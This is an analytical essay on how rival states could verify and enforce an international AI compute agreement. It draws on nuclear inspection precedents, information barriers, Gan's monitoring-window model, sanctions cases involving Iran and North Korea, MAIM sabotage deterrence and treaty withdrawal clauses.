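Inspecting even a commercial data centre could expose military secrets, because armed forces are customers too. The US Defense Department buys cloud computing from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle under a 2022 contract worth up to $9 billion, although its most secret work runs in restricted facilities. An inspector in a shared building might learn where to cut the power, how much computing the military buys, or which software flaws would let an attacker in. The worst loss would be the model weights, because a spy who copied them would need only enough chips to run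 the model, whereas one who copied a warhead design would still need plutonium.

An operator could reduce the risk by moving military work into a separate hall and opening the rest to inspectors. Harack and colleagues list keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites among their best practices. However, with military work in its own hall, an enemy would know which building to bomb, and anyone cheating would have an obvious place to hide violations.

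The two leading AI powers, the United States and China, would also start from different positions on inspection. During the Cold War, the United States favoured inspections partly because its open society had already made so much public, while the Soviet Union had more secrets left to protect. China may now be wary of inspections for the same reason the Soviet Union was. It accepts international inspectors at chemical plants and some civilian nuclear sites, but it has never let foreigners count its nuclear weapons.

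### Warheads under covers

The 2010 New START treaty let the United States and Russia count each other's nuclear weapons. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Each side could make up to 18 inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at places that held only undeployed ones.

Inspectors gave at least 32 hours' notice before landing and named the base only after they arrived. The host then told them how many warheads each missile there carried, and the inspectors chose one missile to check. Technicians exposed the front of that missile but kept a separate cover over each object it carried, so the inspectors could count the objects but not study their shape. If the host said one of the objects was not nuclear, the inspectors could test it with a radiation detector.

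A small sample was useful because the host had to commit itself before it knew which missile the inspectors would choose. Suppose a country had 500 missiles and had put too many warheads on 50 of them. Ten random checks in a year would have about a 65% chance of finding at least one, and thirty checks over three years about a 96% chance. The annual quota also let each government work out in advance how much the other could see.

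The two countries carried out 328 inspections before the pandemic stopped them in March 2020. President Biden extended the treaty by five years in 2021 without conditions, although some experts had wanted a shorter extension tied to further talks, according to *Future of Arms Control In Its Past*, from the Washington defence think tank CSBA. Inspections never resumed. The method had protected both sides' secrets for nine years, but Russia still suspended its participation in February 2023, during its war in Ukraine, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

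### A detector that answers yes or no

Covering weapons is enough when inspectors only need to count them. The Trilateral Initiative, which the United States, Russia and the IAEA began in September 1996, posed a harder problem. The two governments planned to put plutonium from dismantled weapons into storage under IAEA inspection, and the agency needed to confirm that the contents of the sealed containers matched their labels. A full measurement would have revealed how the weapons were built. Many of the agency's inspectors came from countries that had promised never to acquire nuclear weapons, so showing them the readings could have helped those weapons spread.

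Engineers answered with the information barrier, equipment that measures something secret and shows the inspector only whether it passes. One version, which Russian scientists built with American support, worked roughly as follows:

1. A worker places the sealed container inside a shielded chamber.
2. One detector records gamma rays, whose energies show whether plutonium is present and whether its mix of isotopes suits a weapon.
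3. Another detector counts neutrons, which, together with the isotope mix, give the mass.
4. A computer inside the shielding compares the results with agreed limits, for example at least two kilograms.
5. A green or red light comes on for each property, and the machine erases the measurements.

The host and the inspector each have a reason to distrust this box. The host must be sure that it does not store readings, transmit them or leak them through small changes in its power use. The inspector must be sure that nobody has rigged it to show green regardless of what it measures. Each would like to examine the box alone, but whoever does so could tamper with it. Once the box has measured a secret item, the host will never let the inspector take it home.

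One way to guard against a rigged information barrier is to build several identical copies. The inspector picks one at random for use and takes another away to dismantle, so a host that rigged some copies risks being caught. Both sides can also openly test the device on plutonium whose properties aren't secret. A simple processor also helps, because a hidden trap is less likely in an old chip with few parts. In 2019 the physicists Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser built an information barrier around a 1975 processor with about 3,500 transistors for this reason.

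The Trilateral Initiative ended in 2002 without an agreement that either government was willing to put into force. The Russian device worked in a demonstration at Sarov in 2009. Even a perfect device would have confirmed only that a container held enough plutonium of the right kind, not that the plutonium came from a particular warhead.

### Information barriers for computing

Designers of AI verification want the same effect, which Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* calls "structured transparency". Inspectors would check a narrow claim without receiving model weights, customer data or details of the infrastructure. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would instead send unfiltered reports to both governments.

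Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, one of which is network taps. The taps could record either the traffic between chips or only a hash of it, a short fingerprint of the data. The hash cannot be used to reconstruct a model, but if the operator later hands over false records of what the chips did, rerunning the recorded computation will produce a different hash.

The taps still need electronics that both sides trust, which brings back the problem of the rigged box. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) aims to fingerprint everything that enters or leaves a cluster without relying on any processor that both parties have to trust. Such a record would help inspectors confirm declared work and account for the rest of the cluster's time.

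Rerunning the work takes real AI chips, so the nuclear precedent is less reassuring here. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, more than twenty million times as many as the processor in Kütt and Glaser's device, and nobody can check them all for traps. The shared data centre that Harack and colleagues propose could stand on neutral ground, which suits a state that fears tampering by its rival. A government with secret military models would probably prefer one of Baker and colleagues' small trusted clusters on its own soil, with no equipment ever leaving the site.

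Cryptography might eventually remove the need to trust the machine. Dong, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, points out in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that modern methods can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing anything about a model's weights or data. But producing such a proof for a large model takes far more computing than the original calculation, so the approach is more promising for checking a single test result than a whole training run.

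### One inspection from start to finish

A hypothetical example makes the steps easier to judge. A country declares a data centre with 50,000 chips, and its armed forces use 10,000 of them. The treaty forbids any training run above 10^25 FLOP unless the model passes agreed tests.

Before inspections begin, engineers from both sides agree on the checking software and on how much unexplained computing to tolerate. The inspectors pick network taps at random from a larger batch, the operator installs them, and both sides seal them. Throughout March, the taps store fingerprints on site. The operator records each job's start time, number of chips and saved checkpoints. The contents of military jobs stay encrypted, but their chip-hours and fingerprints do not.

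On 1 April the operator submits a log, which it cannot change afterwards. The two sides draw the sample only after the log is submitted, by combining random numbers that each committed to in advance, so that neither can steer the result. They select 300 of 10,000 stretches of work, the same sample size as in the earlier proof-of-learning example.

The operator's own staff carry the encrypted files for those stretches to the trusted cluster. The cluster decrypts them inside its sealed enclosure, repeats the work and compares the fingerprints with those from the taps. It also checks whether any run exceeded the ceiling, including runs the operator split into several jobs. Separate software adds up the month's computing. For example, 50,000 chips provide 37.2 million chip-hours in March. If the logged work adds up to 36.5 million, 700,000 chip-hours are unaccounted for.

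At the speed used in earlier examples, 700,000 chip-hours amount to about 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the ceiling. The inspectors could reasonably pass the site for March, but they would have to carry the gap forward into later months' totals, because ten such months could conceal a forbidden run. Both governments then receive only a "pass" or "fail", and the cluster erases its memory.

That answer reveals almost nothing. Even if the cluster reported a verdict on each of the 300 stretches, it would disclose at most 300 bits, whereas a one-terabyte model contains 8 trillion. A rigged cluster could still leak more through its timing or power draw, so the enclosure has to block those leaks too.

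A faulty chip could cause a mismatch, so after a "fail" the operator would get a chance to explain and both sides would draw a second sample. If the mismatch persisted, the inspected state might have to reveal more than it wanted in order to clear its name. A government that feared this would insist that the treaty set out the follow-up steps in advance.

Unlike reruns, tests of a model's abilities create a risk whether or not the host sees the questions beforehand. If the host sees them, it can train the model to fail. If the questions stay secret, an inspector could slip in one about real war plans and learn something from the score. Harack and colleagues recommend making the infrastructure transparent but keeping the test content secret. The host would then need some other assurance about the questions, perhaps from a referee both sides had approved.

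### Research that both sides can trust

If one country develops the taps and clusters alone, the other will suspect a trap. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published by the Safe AI Forum on 24 November, addresses this problem. American, Chinese and European scholars wrote it together, which is unusual for this subject. The paper examines how governments can turn broad goals into concrete claims that others can check, and discusses three complementary approaches.

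Oversight-based verification most naturally covers checks by people and institutions, such as auditors who visit a company and examine its records. Proof-based verification best fits technical evidence about a claim, such as a rerun or a cryptographic proof, and infrastructure-based verification best fits equipment in chips, networks or a shared data centre. The hypothetical inspection above used all three, since people drew the sample, a rerun tested the claim, and taps supplied the evidence.

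Shih and colleagues stress that these methods differ in maturity. They recommend developing them through research that both sides trust, with more testing and the involvement of public authorities and industry. They present the work as preparation for more capable AI, which may call for more ambitious arrangements, not as a system that governments could install now.

American and Soviet scientists did something similar in 1988. Their governments had signed a treaty limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons but disagreed about how to measure an explosion. In the Joint Verification Experiment, each side took its instruments to the other's test site and measured a blast there. The treaty came into force in 1990, after the two governments agreed on new verification rules. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues,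 2025) treats the experiment as a precedent for joint work on AI verification.

An AI version could start with a small cluster, an unclassified model and teams from both countries trying to cheat. Neither side would reveal a weapon, though each would learn how the other breaks into hardware. The US-China dialogue could host this work. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that Washington use the dialogue to prepare verification measures.

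### If military data centres stay closed

Protecting military secrets during inspections may seem pointless if governments exempt their armed forces from inspection, as paragraph 14 of the nuclear model agreement lets them do for submarine fuel. Political signs suggest they would. Zhang (2026), in *中美AI合作有何新空间*, a commentary in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, wants China and the United States to cooperate widely on AI safety but strictly limit cooperation on military AI and other sensitive technologies.

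The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran provided thorough monitoring of reactors and enrichment plants but no routine monitoring of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a bomb. Critics called this a loophole, but Coe and Vaynman argue that access to the bases would have given the United States a list of targets, so Iran might have refused any deal that included it. Iran could not build a bomb without nuclear material, and inspectors were watching the plants that produced it.

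Partial coverage of AI would work in the same way if the treaty capped the exempt share. Suppose a country has a million chips and may exempt 20,000 of them from inspection. In a year, those 20,000 could perform about 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is 25 times the EU's notification threshold and enough to train a substantial model, but only a fiftieth of what all million chips could perform. Inspecting the other 980,000 would make it hard for the army to borrow any of them. The exemption also weakens the treaty less than it first appears to, because small weapons models would fall below a compute limit anyway.

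The comparison with Iran is weaker for models that already exist. An army can copy a civilian model without a hidden plant, and inspectors would not see what it did with the copy if they had only partial coverage, as under the tighter exemption modelled on Canada's talks.

Inspectors would also have to confirm, without going inside, that the exempt hall stayed within its cap. Under the INF Treaty, American inspectors lived beside the Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and checked what came out of its gate. Inspectors at a closed hall could watch deliveries of chips and put a sealed meter on the power line, with an information barrier that showed only whether consumption had stayed below the limit. The army would not have to disclose how many chips it had. But newer chips do more computation per watt, so the army would have to disclose each time it replaced its hardware, and the parties would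 then have to lower the power limit.

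## Deterring and answering a violation

When a sealed power meter reads above its limit, or a trusted cluster reports a "fail", the other parties have a reason to act, but the alert does not itself stop the forbidden work. Whether they can still act in time depends on the response window, the period in which they can undo the advantage a violation would bring.

### How long the others have

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, calculates how long that window would be in one hypothetical agreement and how much monitoring the parties would need. Two countries pause the development of more capable AI for 36 months, when the leader is six months ahead. If the follower secretly carries on, it needs twelve months to catch up, because 81% of its early progress comes from absorbing the leader's ideas, and its progress slows as the gap closes and fewer of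 these are left. The leader therefore has twelve months to discover the cheating and restart its own work.

Each country's payoff is its chance of avoiding catastrophe times the value of what it would then have, minus its costs. Survival is worth 1, and full control of the technology adds another 4.

| Outcome for one country | Chance of catastrophe | Share of control | Cost | Payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
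| C: both pause | 10% | Half | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| T: it advances and nobody answers | 20% | All | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| R: both race | 40% | Half | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| S: it waits while the other advances | 20% | None | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Mutual restraint, for example, gives 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, no matter what the other does.

Let m be the average number of findings per month that monitoring produces while a country is cheating. The chance that none arrives within a window of w months is e^(−mw). A cheat who escapes gets T, while one who is caught ends up in a race and gets R. Honesty pays at least as well as cheating when

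m ≥ x / w, where x = ln((T − R) / (C − R))

The quantity x measures the temptation to cheat. Here it is ln(2.2 / 1.5), or 0.383, so a twelve-month window requires about 0.032 findings per month. At that rate, a cheat has a 32% chance of being caught in time. The simpler inequality for secret weapons programmes in the first section gives the same 32% for these payoffs, but it leaves out how quickly the cheating must be discovered.

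Monitoring also costs money, and a country will pay no more for it than it gains from the agreement. If each unit of m costs each country k, then

m ≤ (C − R) / k

With k at 27, the limit is 1.5 / 27, or about 0.056 findings per month. The two conditions can both hold only if the window is at least 0.383 / 0.0556, or 6.89 months. With a shorter window, the drawbacks of monitoring enough to deter cheating outweigh the benefits of the agreement.

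The window starts at twelve months and shrinks as the pause continues. Neither country's AI systems improve during the pause, but both countries keep installing chips. In the model, compute doubles every six months, so a secret project that starts later runs faster.

| Month of the pause | Response window in months | Findings needed per month | Cost to each country |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 0.86 |
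| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.01 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 1.80 |

Each country gains 1.5 from cooperating. The window for detecting a violation shrinks during the pause, so inspectors who need ten months are fast enough at the start but too slow a year later. By month 18.9 the window is down to 6.89 months, and after that the two governments would no longer both pay for enough monitoring. An outside observer would not notice the change, because the gap between the two countries' models is the same as on the first day.

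Halving the cost of monitoring reduces the window needed to 3.45 months, and the agreement then holds until month 31.8. By then the scheduled end of the pause is so close that the leader would restart before a cheat could catch up. Doubling the cost raises the window needed to 13.8 months, more than the countries ever have, so they would never sign. Slow decisions also bring the last workable date forward, from month 18.9 to 14.8 if the leader needs one month to restart its programme, and to 10.9 if it needs two.

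Faster growth in compute has a similar effect. If compute doubles every three months, the agreement also lasts only until month 10.9. A treaty that stopped the parties from adding chips would therefore keep the window open much longer, unless better algorithms made up for the missing chips.

### When deterrence fails

For weapons, the model's rate of timely detection matters more than the dates. At the deterrence threshold, monitors catch only 32% of cheats in time, so a government that went ahead anyway would have a 68% chance of success. A tax office can tolerate those odds because it loses only a little money on each cheat it misses, but missing a weapons programme could cause the other side to lose a war.

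Suppose the parties wanted to cut the chance of a successful breakout to 10% while they still had a twelve-month window. They would need

m = ln(10) / 12 ≈ 0.19

findings per month. That is about three and a half times the most that either would pay for. It would cost each of them 5.2, to protect an agreement worth 1.5. Even if they spent the whole 1.5 on monitoring, a breakout at the start of the pause would still succeed about half the time. To reach 10%, the cost per unit would have to fall from 27 to below 8.

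Gan chose these inputs to illustrate the method. The numbers assigned to survival and control are not based on evidence, and the dates are not predictions of how long a real treaty would last. The model also assumes that every finding is true. It counts the resources that monitoring uses but leaves out the risk of exposing military secrets, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle.

The model also concerns a pause in development, not the use of weapons. A state that adapted an existing AI model for an attack would not have to catch up, so the window could be far shorter than a year. If it were one month and the payoffs stayed the same, deterrence would require 0.38 findings per month, nearly seven times the rate the parties would pay for. The model does suit weapons better than commerce in one respect, because it treats a temporary lead as decisive, although in Gan's simulation the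 original leader still reaches the most advanced stage first. A brief lead is worth the risk mainly to someone who can use it at once, as an army might.

Closely matched rivals have less time to answer a violation. According to Gan, a follower six months behind but with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. No agreement could begin at the original cost of monitoring, but one could at half that cost. If the two countries are level, any secret progress immediately puts the violator ahead, so an agreement works only if a small lead is harmless. Cooperation lasts until month 12.4 if a lead must reach twelve months to be decisive, but never starts if six months is enough.

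Deterrence also fails if the victim would rather not respond. With the payoffs above, restarting the race is worth 1.0 and waiting only 0.6, so the threat to restart is believable. But Gan also tested the much higher danger assumed in the scenario behind the model, an 80% chance that a race ends in catastrophe. The leader would then rather tolerate the cheating than join the race, so for the first six months no amount of monitoring deters anyone. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less deadly, and the agreement is workable from month 6.1 to month 10.4. A government that greatly fears a race has trouble threatening to restart one, and Forethought raised much the same worry about the chip keys in Plan A.

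A term committing both countries to the same amount of safety research during the pause would help. It makes restraint safer and so more valuable, and in the main example it moves the last workable date from month 18.9 to month 25.5.

### The Security Council

In the model, a victim answers a violation by resuming its own programme. Nuclear treaties provide a collective answer instead. If the IAEA's Board of Governors finds that a state has broken its safeguards agreement, the agency's statute requires the Board to report the state to the Security Council. Any sanctions need nine of the fifteen votes there and no veto from a permanent member.

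North Korea shows how much can go wrong between detecting a violation and responding to it. It joined the NPT in 1985 but did not let inspectors in until 1992. Their samples indicated that it had extracted plutonium more often than it had declared. When the IAEA asked to examine two suspected waste sites, North Korea announced in March 1993 that it would leave the treaty. It suspended the withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect, and in 1994 agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium programme under IAEA monitoring.

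That agreement collapsed in late 2002, after American officials accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving the NPT, and argued that only one day of its original three months' notice remained. Many governments still do not recognise the withdrawal. The IAEA's Board referred the case to the Security Council in February 2003, but the Council did not impose sanctions over the nuclear programme until October 2006, days after North Korea tested a bomb.

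The inspectors had done their job in 1992, and North Korea withdrew openly in 2003. The other states then had more than three years to respond before the test, but they had no response they were willing to use. North Korean artillery could hit Seoul, China feared that the government in Pyongyang would collapse, and the United States was about to invade Iraq, so in Gan's terms the other states preferred waiting.

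Vetoes have since weakened the response further. In May 2022, China and Russia vetoed new sanctions over North Korean missile tests. In March 2024, a Russian veto ended the panel of experts that had tracked violations of the existing sanctions. Russia was by then receiving North Korean arms for its war in Ukraine.

A treaty can be written so that a permanent member's veto can bring sanctions back but cannot block them. After the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, the UN Security Council lifted its sanctions on the condition that they would return 30 days after a participant in the deal complained of a serious breach, unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned that September, although Iran, Russia and China disputed their legality.

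An AI treaty could suspend chip sales to a violator in the same way. That would hurt a country that imports its chips, but it would do much less against the United States or China, as is also true of the trade ban that backs certification.

### Iran since the 2025 strikes

Reimposing sanctions on Iran did not bring inspectors back to its main sites. In June 2025, the IAEA's Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, after Iran had failed for more than six years to resolve the agency's questions about traces of uranium at undeclared sites. On 12 June, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) explains that inspectors planned to visit the plant on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that day. The United States joined the campaign, which lasted twelve days.

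The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be working, but Iran has not said where the enriched uranium is. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reported in November 2026 that the stock was still unaccounted for.

In late June 2025, Iran's parliament passed a law suspending cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). That November, the IAEA (2025) told its Board that inspectors had returned to many of the sites that the strikes had not hit. A second war began on 28 February 2026, and more nuclear facilities came under attack, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). In June, the two sides signed a memorandum on ending the war. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, then said inspections would go ahead, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections*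 (2026). However, Iran did not let inspectors into any declared facility over the summer.

The IAEA Board had put off reporting Iran to the Security Council at five meetings, hoping that Iran would cooperate if given more time. The UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a joint statement with France, Germany and the United States, lists the postponements and concludes that more time was unlikely to help. On 9 September 2026, the Board voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). It was the first such report on Iran in twenty years.

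Fifteen months passed between the finding and the report, longer than the window at the start of Gan's example. The comparison is a little unfair, because the Council had already restored its sanctions and two governments had responded with bombing within days of the finding. Still, the delay suggests that a treaty against fast-moving violations could not leave its first response to a committee that meets every few months.

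In the quarter before November 2026, inspectors visited only the undamaged power station at Bushehr. According to a confidential IAEA report quoted by Reuters, the agency "does not know" the exact location of the Isfahan plant or whether it contains nuclear material. Without access, the agency also cannot confirm that nobody has diverted material to a weapon.

The two sides blame each other for this. The four Western governments say that no technical or safety reason now keeps inspectors out, and that no state may suspend its safeguards obligations. Iran answers that the attacks interrupted the inspections. Its ambassador said the accusation reversed cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) by PressTV, an Iranian state outlet. On 29 November, Iran's nuclear chief ruled out inspections of attacked or threatened sites while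 the agency refused to condemn the strikes, according to PressTV's *Iran’s nuclear chief* (2026).

Iran had a record of evasion long before the bombing, so inspections might not have gone smoothly even without it. But the strikes reduced the rest of the world's knowledge of Iran's uranium as well as Iran's capacity to enrich it. Inspectors were measuring the uranium before June 2025 and have not seen it since. The Jerusalem Post quotes Grossi as saying that a deal between Washington and Tehran without verification would be "no agreement".

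### Sabotage in place of a treaty

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose relying openly on the threat of attack. They argue that a state would sooner wreck a rival's AI project than let the rival gain a decisive advantage. If each side expects this, neither has much reason to seek such an advantage. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

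An attacker could start by spying on a project, then escalate to corrupting a training run through a covert cyberattack, disabling a data centre's power or cooling, and finally bombing it. Hendrycks and his co-authors think this threat already exists, because frontier data centres are large and fragile. They want governments to make deterrence more stable by clarifying what would provoke an attack, building data centres away from cities, and accepting enough openness to avoid mistaken attacks. They don't expect the threat to deter terrorists, so they want to stop terrorists from getting advanced chips and model weights.

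MAIM is attractive because it needs no council, no vote and no consent from the violator. It would also reduce the monitoring that deterrence requires. Gan's game has no punishment beyond a return to the race, but one is easy to add. If sabotage cut a caught cheat's payoff from 1.0 to zero, the temptation would become ln(3.2 / 2.5), or 0.247. The parties would then need a window of only 4.4 months, and the agreement would last until about month 30. A harsher penalty makes an attempt less likely, but if the parties reduced monitoring to the level deterrence then required, a breakout at the threshold would succeed 78% of the time instead of 68%.

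A state can only sabotage a project it has found, so much of the case for MAIM depends on espionage. MAIM's defenders can point out that big projects employ many people, that leading laboratories leak, and that the threat doesn't require certainty, as the calculation above shows. These arguments are reasonable for a training run on 100,000 chips but weak for a small team that adapts an existing model.

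It is also unclear what should trigger an attack, because outsiders can seldom tell what a training run is for, and AI improves in small steps, none of which seems worth a war. Deterrence worked during the Cold War despite vague thresholds, and the parties could agree on a clearer one, such as a ceiling on training compute. But someone would then have to verify compliance with the ceiling, which the threat of attack was meant to make unnecessary.

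The most serious objection is that the United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and either might treat a strike on its largest data centres as the start of a war. Supporters reply that sabotage would begin with deniable cyberattacks, which fall well short of such a strike. But a company whose training run keeps failing because of a deniable attack may blame a software fault, and its government would then not learn which line it had crossed. A rival may also consider anything stronger than a cyberattack too dangerous and do nothing, which would make the threat hollow.

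Even successful sabotage may only delay a violator. Around 2010, the Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed about a thousand enrichment machines at Natanz in Iran. Iran replaced them and later built many more. An AI developer could recover faster, because it can restart a spoiled training run from the last saved copy, and a finished model survives the loss of its data centre if a copy exists elsewhere. The developer can also move its data centres underground or spread them out. Gan cites Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) for the general point that advances in technology can make deterrence temporary.

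MAIM is aimed at a bid for overwhelming superiority, so it does not cover most of the weaponisation that oversight is meant to prevent. No government would bomb a data centre because a rival had improved its targeting software. MAIM could also undermine inspections, because a state that expects sabotage has good reason not to declare where its data centres are. But a clean inspection result would give a nervous rival a reason not to attack, and Hendrycks and his co-authors favour some inspections for that purpose. Iran's experience suggests that inspections may stop after an attack, so governments should count on having them only beforehand.

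### Leaving with notice

A party can also escape its obligations lawfully by withdrawing. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveys the exit clauses of earlier agreements to see what an AI treaty should copy. It finds that they mostly deal with a state that wants to leave early, and finds none that sets out the conditions under which the agreement has served its purpose and ends for everyone.

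| Agreement | Notice required | Who has used the clause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Two years, ending in 1936 at the earliest | Japan |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Three months | North Korea, though many states dispute it |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Six months | United States |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Three months | Nobody |
| START, 1991 | Six months | Nobody |
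| Paris Agreement, 2015 | One year, after an initial three | United States, twice |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | One year, or longer during a war | Nobody |

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) requires three months' notice of withdrawal, not the six that Finke gives. Several other arms treaties share the NPT's condition of "extraordinary events" and let the departing party judge whether it is met. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 because it wanted defences against terrorists and hostile smaller states, and Russia could not stop it.

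Even without the clause, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows the parties to end a treaty if they all agree, and in rare cases allows one party to withdraw because circumstances have fundamentally changed. Finke thinks the most likely such change would be an outsider gaining a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members.

Finke's case for four months' notice of withdrawal assumes an agreement between the NATO countries and China that caps the compute used in training. A state that never signed then acquires enough chips for a run at the cap and begins to build a data centre for them. The members need to be free of the cap before the data centre is finished. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so the notice period should be no longer than that. This is fairly short but not unusual, since about 28% of the notice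 periods in a set of 86 international agreements are four months or less. If no outsider could catch up, Finke would leave out the right to withdraw.

The argument is made from the point of view of the state that wants to leave. The states that stay would want longer notice, since they need time to restart their own programmes or prepare a defence. Four months is shorter than the 6.89 months in Gan's example, but Gan's window begins when a rival starts cheating in secret. A notice period begins with an announcement, so the other states can respond from the first day.

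Notice of withdrawal is useful only if the departing state has not already acquired what it needs. North Korea had the reactor, the fuel and the plant to extract plutonium when it gave notice. A state leaving an AI treaty might likewise have spent years buying chips as a member in good standing. The treaty could require those chips to stay under inspection after withdrawal, as some nuclear supply contracts do for the material they cover, though a state that had expelled the inspectors could ignore this too. The 2017 nuclear ban treaty has another safeguard that would suit AI weapons. A party at war when its notice period expires remains bound until the conflict ends.

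Finke would have the cap expire after five years. During that time a new organisation would work out the conditions for safely relaxing it, covering AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the cap for two years or let it lapse. A fixed date is easy to verify, but developers who expected the cap to end would stockpile chips and draw up plans, and they would be most tempted to start early in the final months.

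Five years is also more than three times as long as cooperation lasts in Gan's main example. The two designs differ, though, and a limit on the total number of chips would let cooperation last longer. Gan suggests two other remedies for a long agreement: tightening the detection deadline each year, or setting an earlier date for resuming development.

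## Whether past oversight regimes stopped weapons programmes

An agreement's notice period or expiry date matters only if the agreement was restraining someone. Nobody can yet test whether agreements on AI would do this. Nuclear, biological and chemical weapons treaties have existed for decades, but it is still hard to tell how many weapons programmes they prevented, because the governments most willing to give up a weapon are often those that never wanted it.

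### Comparing members with outsiders

Researchers call this a selection effect, and a made-up example shows how far it can mislead. Suppose 100 states can join a treaty against some weapon. Eighty have no interest in it. The other 20 are interested, and 10 of them would start a programme if nothing stopped them.

In one version of the example, 76 of the uninterested states and four of the interested ones join the treaty, which has no effect. In the other, the same 76 join, but great powers also push 12 of the interested states into joining. Inspections then stop four of the six programmes those 12 would have started.

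| | Treaty that stops nothing | Treaty that stops four programmes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Members | 80 | 88 |
| Programmes among members | 2 (2.5%) | 2 (2.3%) |
| Outsiders | 20 | 12 |
| Programmes among outsiders | 8 (40%) | 4 (33%) |

Anyone who simply compared members with outsiders would be slightly more impressed by the useless treaty.

A treaty can also look weaker than it is, because a government that wants the weapon may join to get civilian technology or to look innocent, and then cheat. Iraq, for example, was a member of the NPT throughout its secret enrichment work.

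CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* describes motives that such figures don't show. Some governments never wanted the bomb and joined the NPT willingly. Others had planned to build one but joined because of pressure from allies or the offer of nuclear technology, and inspections then hindered them. A new leader may regret that his country joined but hesitate to expel the inspectors because that would reveal his plans. All of these governments have reason to claim that they never wanted a bomb. A clean test would require assigning countries to the treaty at random, which is impossible.

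### The Non-Proliferation Treaty in the statistics

According to CSIS, six of 13 statistical studies found that NPT members were less likely to go nuclear. The other seven found mixed results or no significant link.

Fuhrmann and Lupu's *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016) is the most advanced attempt to remove the selection effect. They treated each country in each year as one observation and estimated from the country's circumstances how likely it was to have ratified the treaty. They then paired similar observations, one from a country that had joined and one from a country that had not. Among these pairs, the annual chance of pursuing nuclear weapons was 6.65% for non-members and 1.14% for members.

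The pairs match only on what researchers can measure, and a leader who wants a bomb will try to hide that desire. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that a hidden factor would have to have quite a large effect to reverse their result. Minor gaps in the data are therefore unlikely to reverse it, but the desire for a bomb might, because it could easily have a large effect on both joining the treaty and cheating. Very few countries have built nuclear weapons, and historians often disagree about when a secret programme began or ended, so reclassifying a handful of cases can change a study's findings. CSIS regards the result as strong evidence if hidden factors are limited, but suspects that statistics may never settle the question. Some of the nearly sixfold difference is probably real, but the exact figure is too uncertain to apply to another treaty.

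The historical record also favours the NPT. No country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards, according to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*. But this is a narrow measure, because it counts North Korea as a success until 2003, although North Korea had by then extracted plutonium and was only a few years from a nuclear test.

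In *Signing Away the Bomb* (2022), Kaplow sets out to explain why the Non-Proliferation Treaty has done so well despite lacking many features of effective institutions. In an article the same year, he analysed weapons programmes from 1968 to 2010 and found that members were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons when there had been more violations recently. He argues that each state complies only while it expects others to, and that it judges this by the treaty's track record. A dangerous decade could also produce this pattern by giving several governments a reason to arm at once. If Kaplow is right, though, the first unanswered breach of an AI treaty would make other members more likely to break it.

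In a 2024 article, Kaplow also tested whether the causes of proliferation have stayed the same. He built statistical models on successive historical periods and checked how well each predicted proliferation in other periods. The causes had shifted, so an estimate from one period may not hold in another, even for nuclear weapons.

### Sanctions that never had to happen

A treaty needs somebody to punish cheating, and for nuclear weapons that has often been the United States. Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, studied countries worldwide from 1950 to 2000, using a new data set of American sanctions over nuclear programmes and detailed case studies of South Korea and Taiwan. In the late 1970s, Congress made the threat of sanctions credible by writing it into law. Miller found that sanctions since then have failed to stop programmes already under way but have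 deterred other states from starting one.

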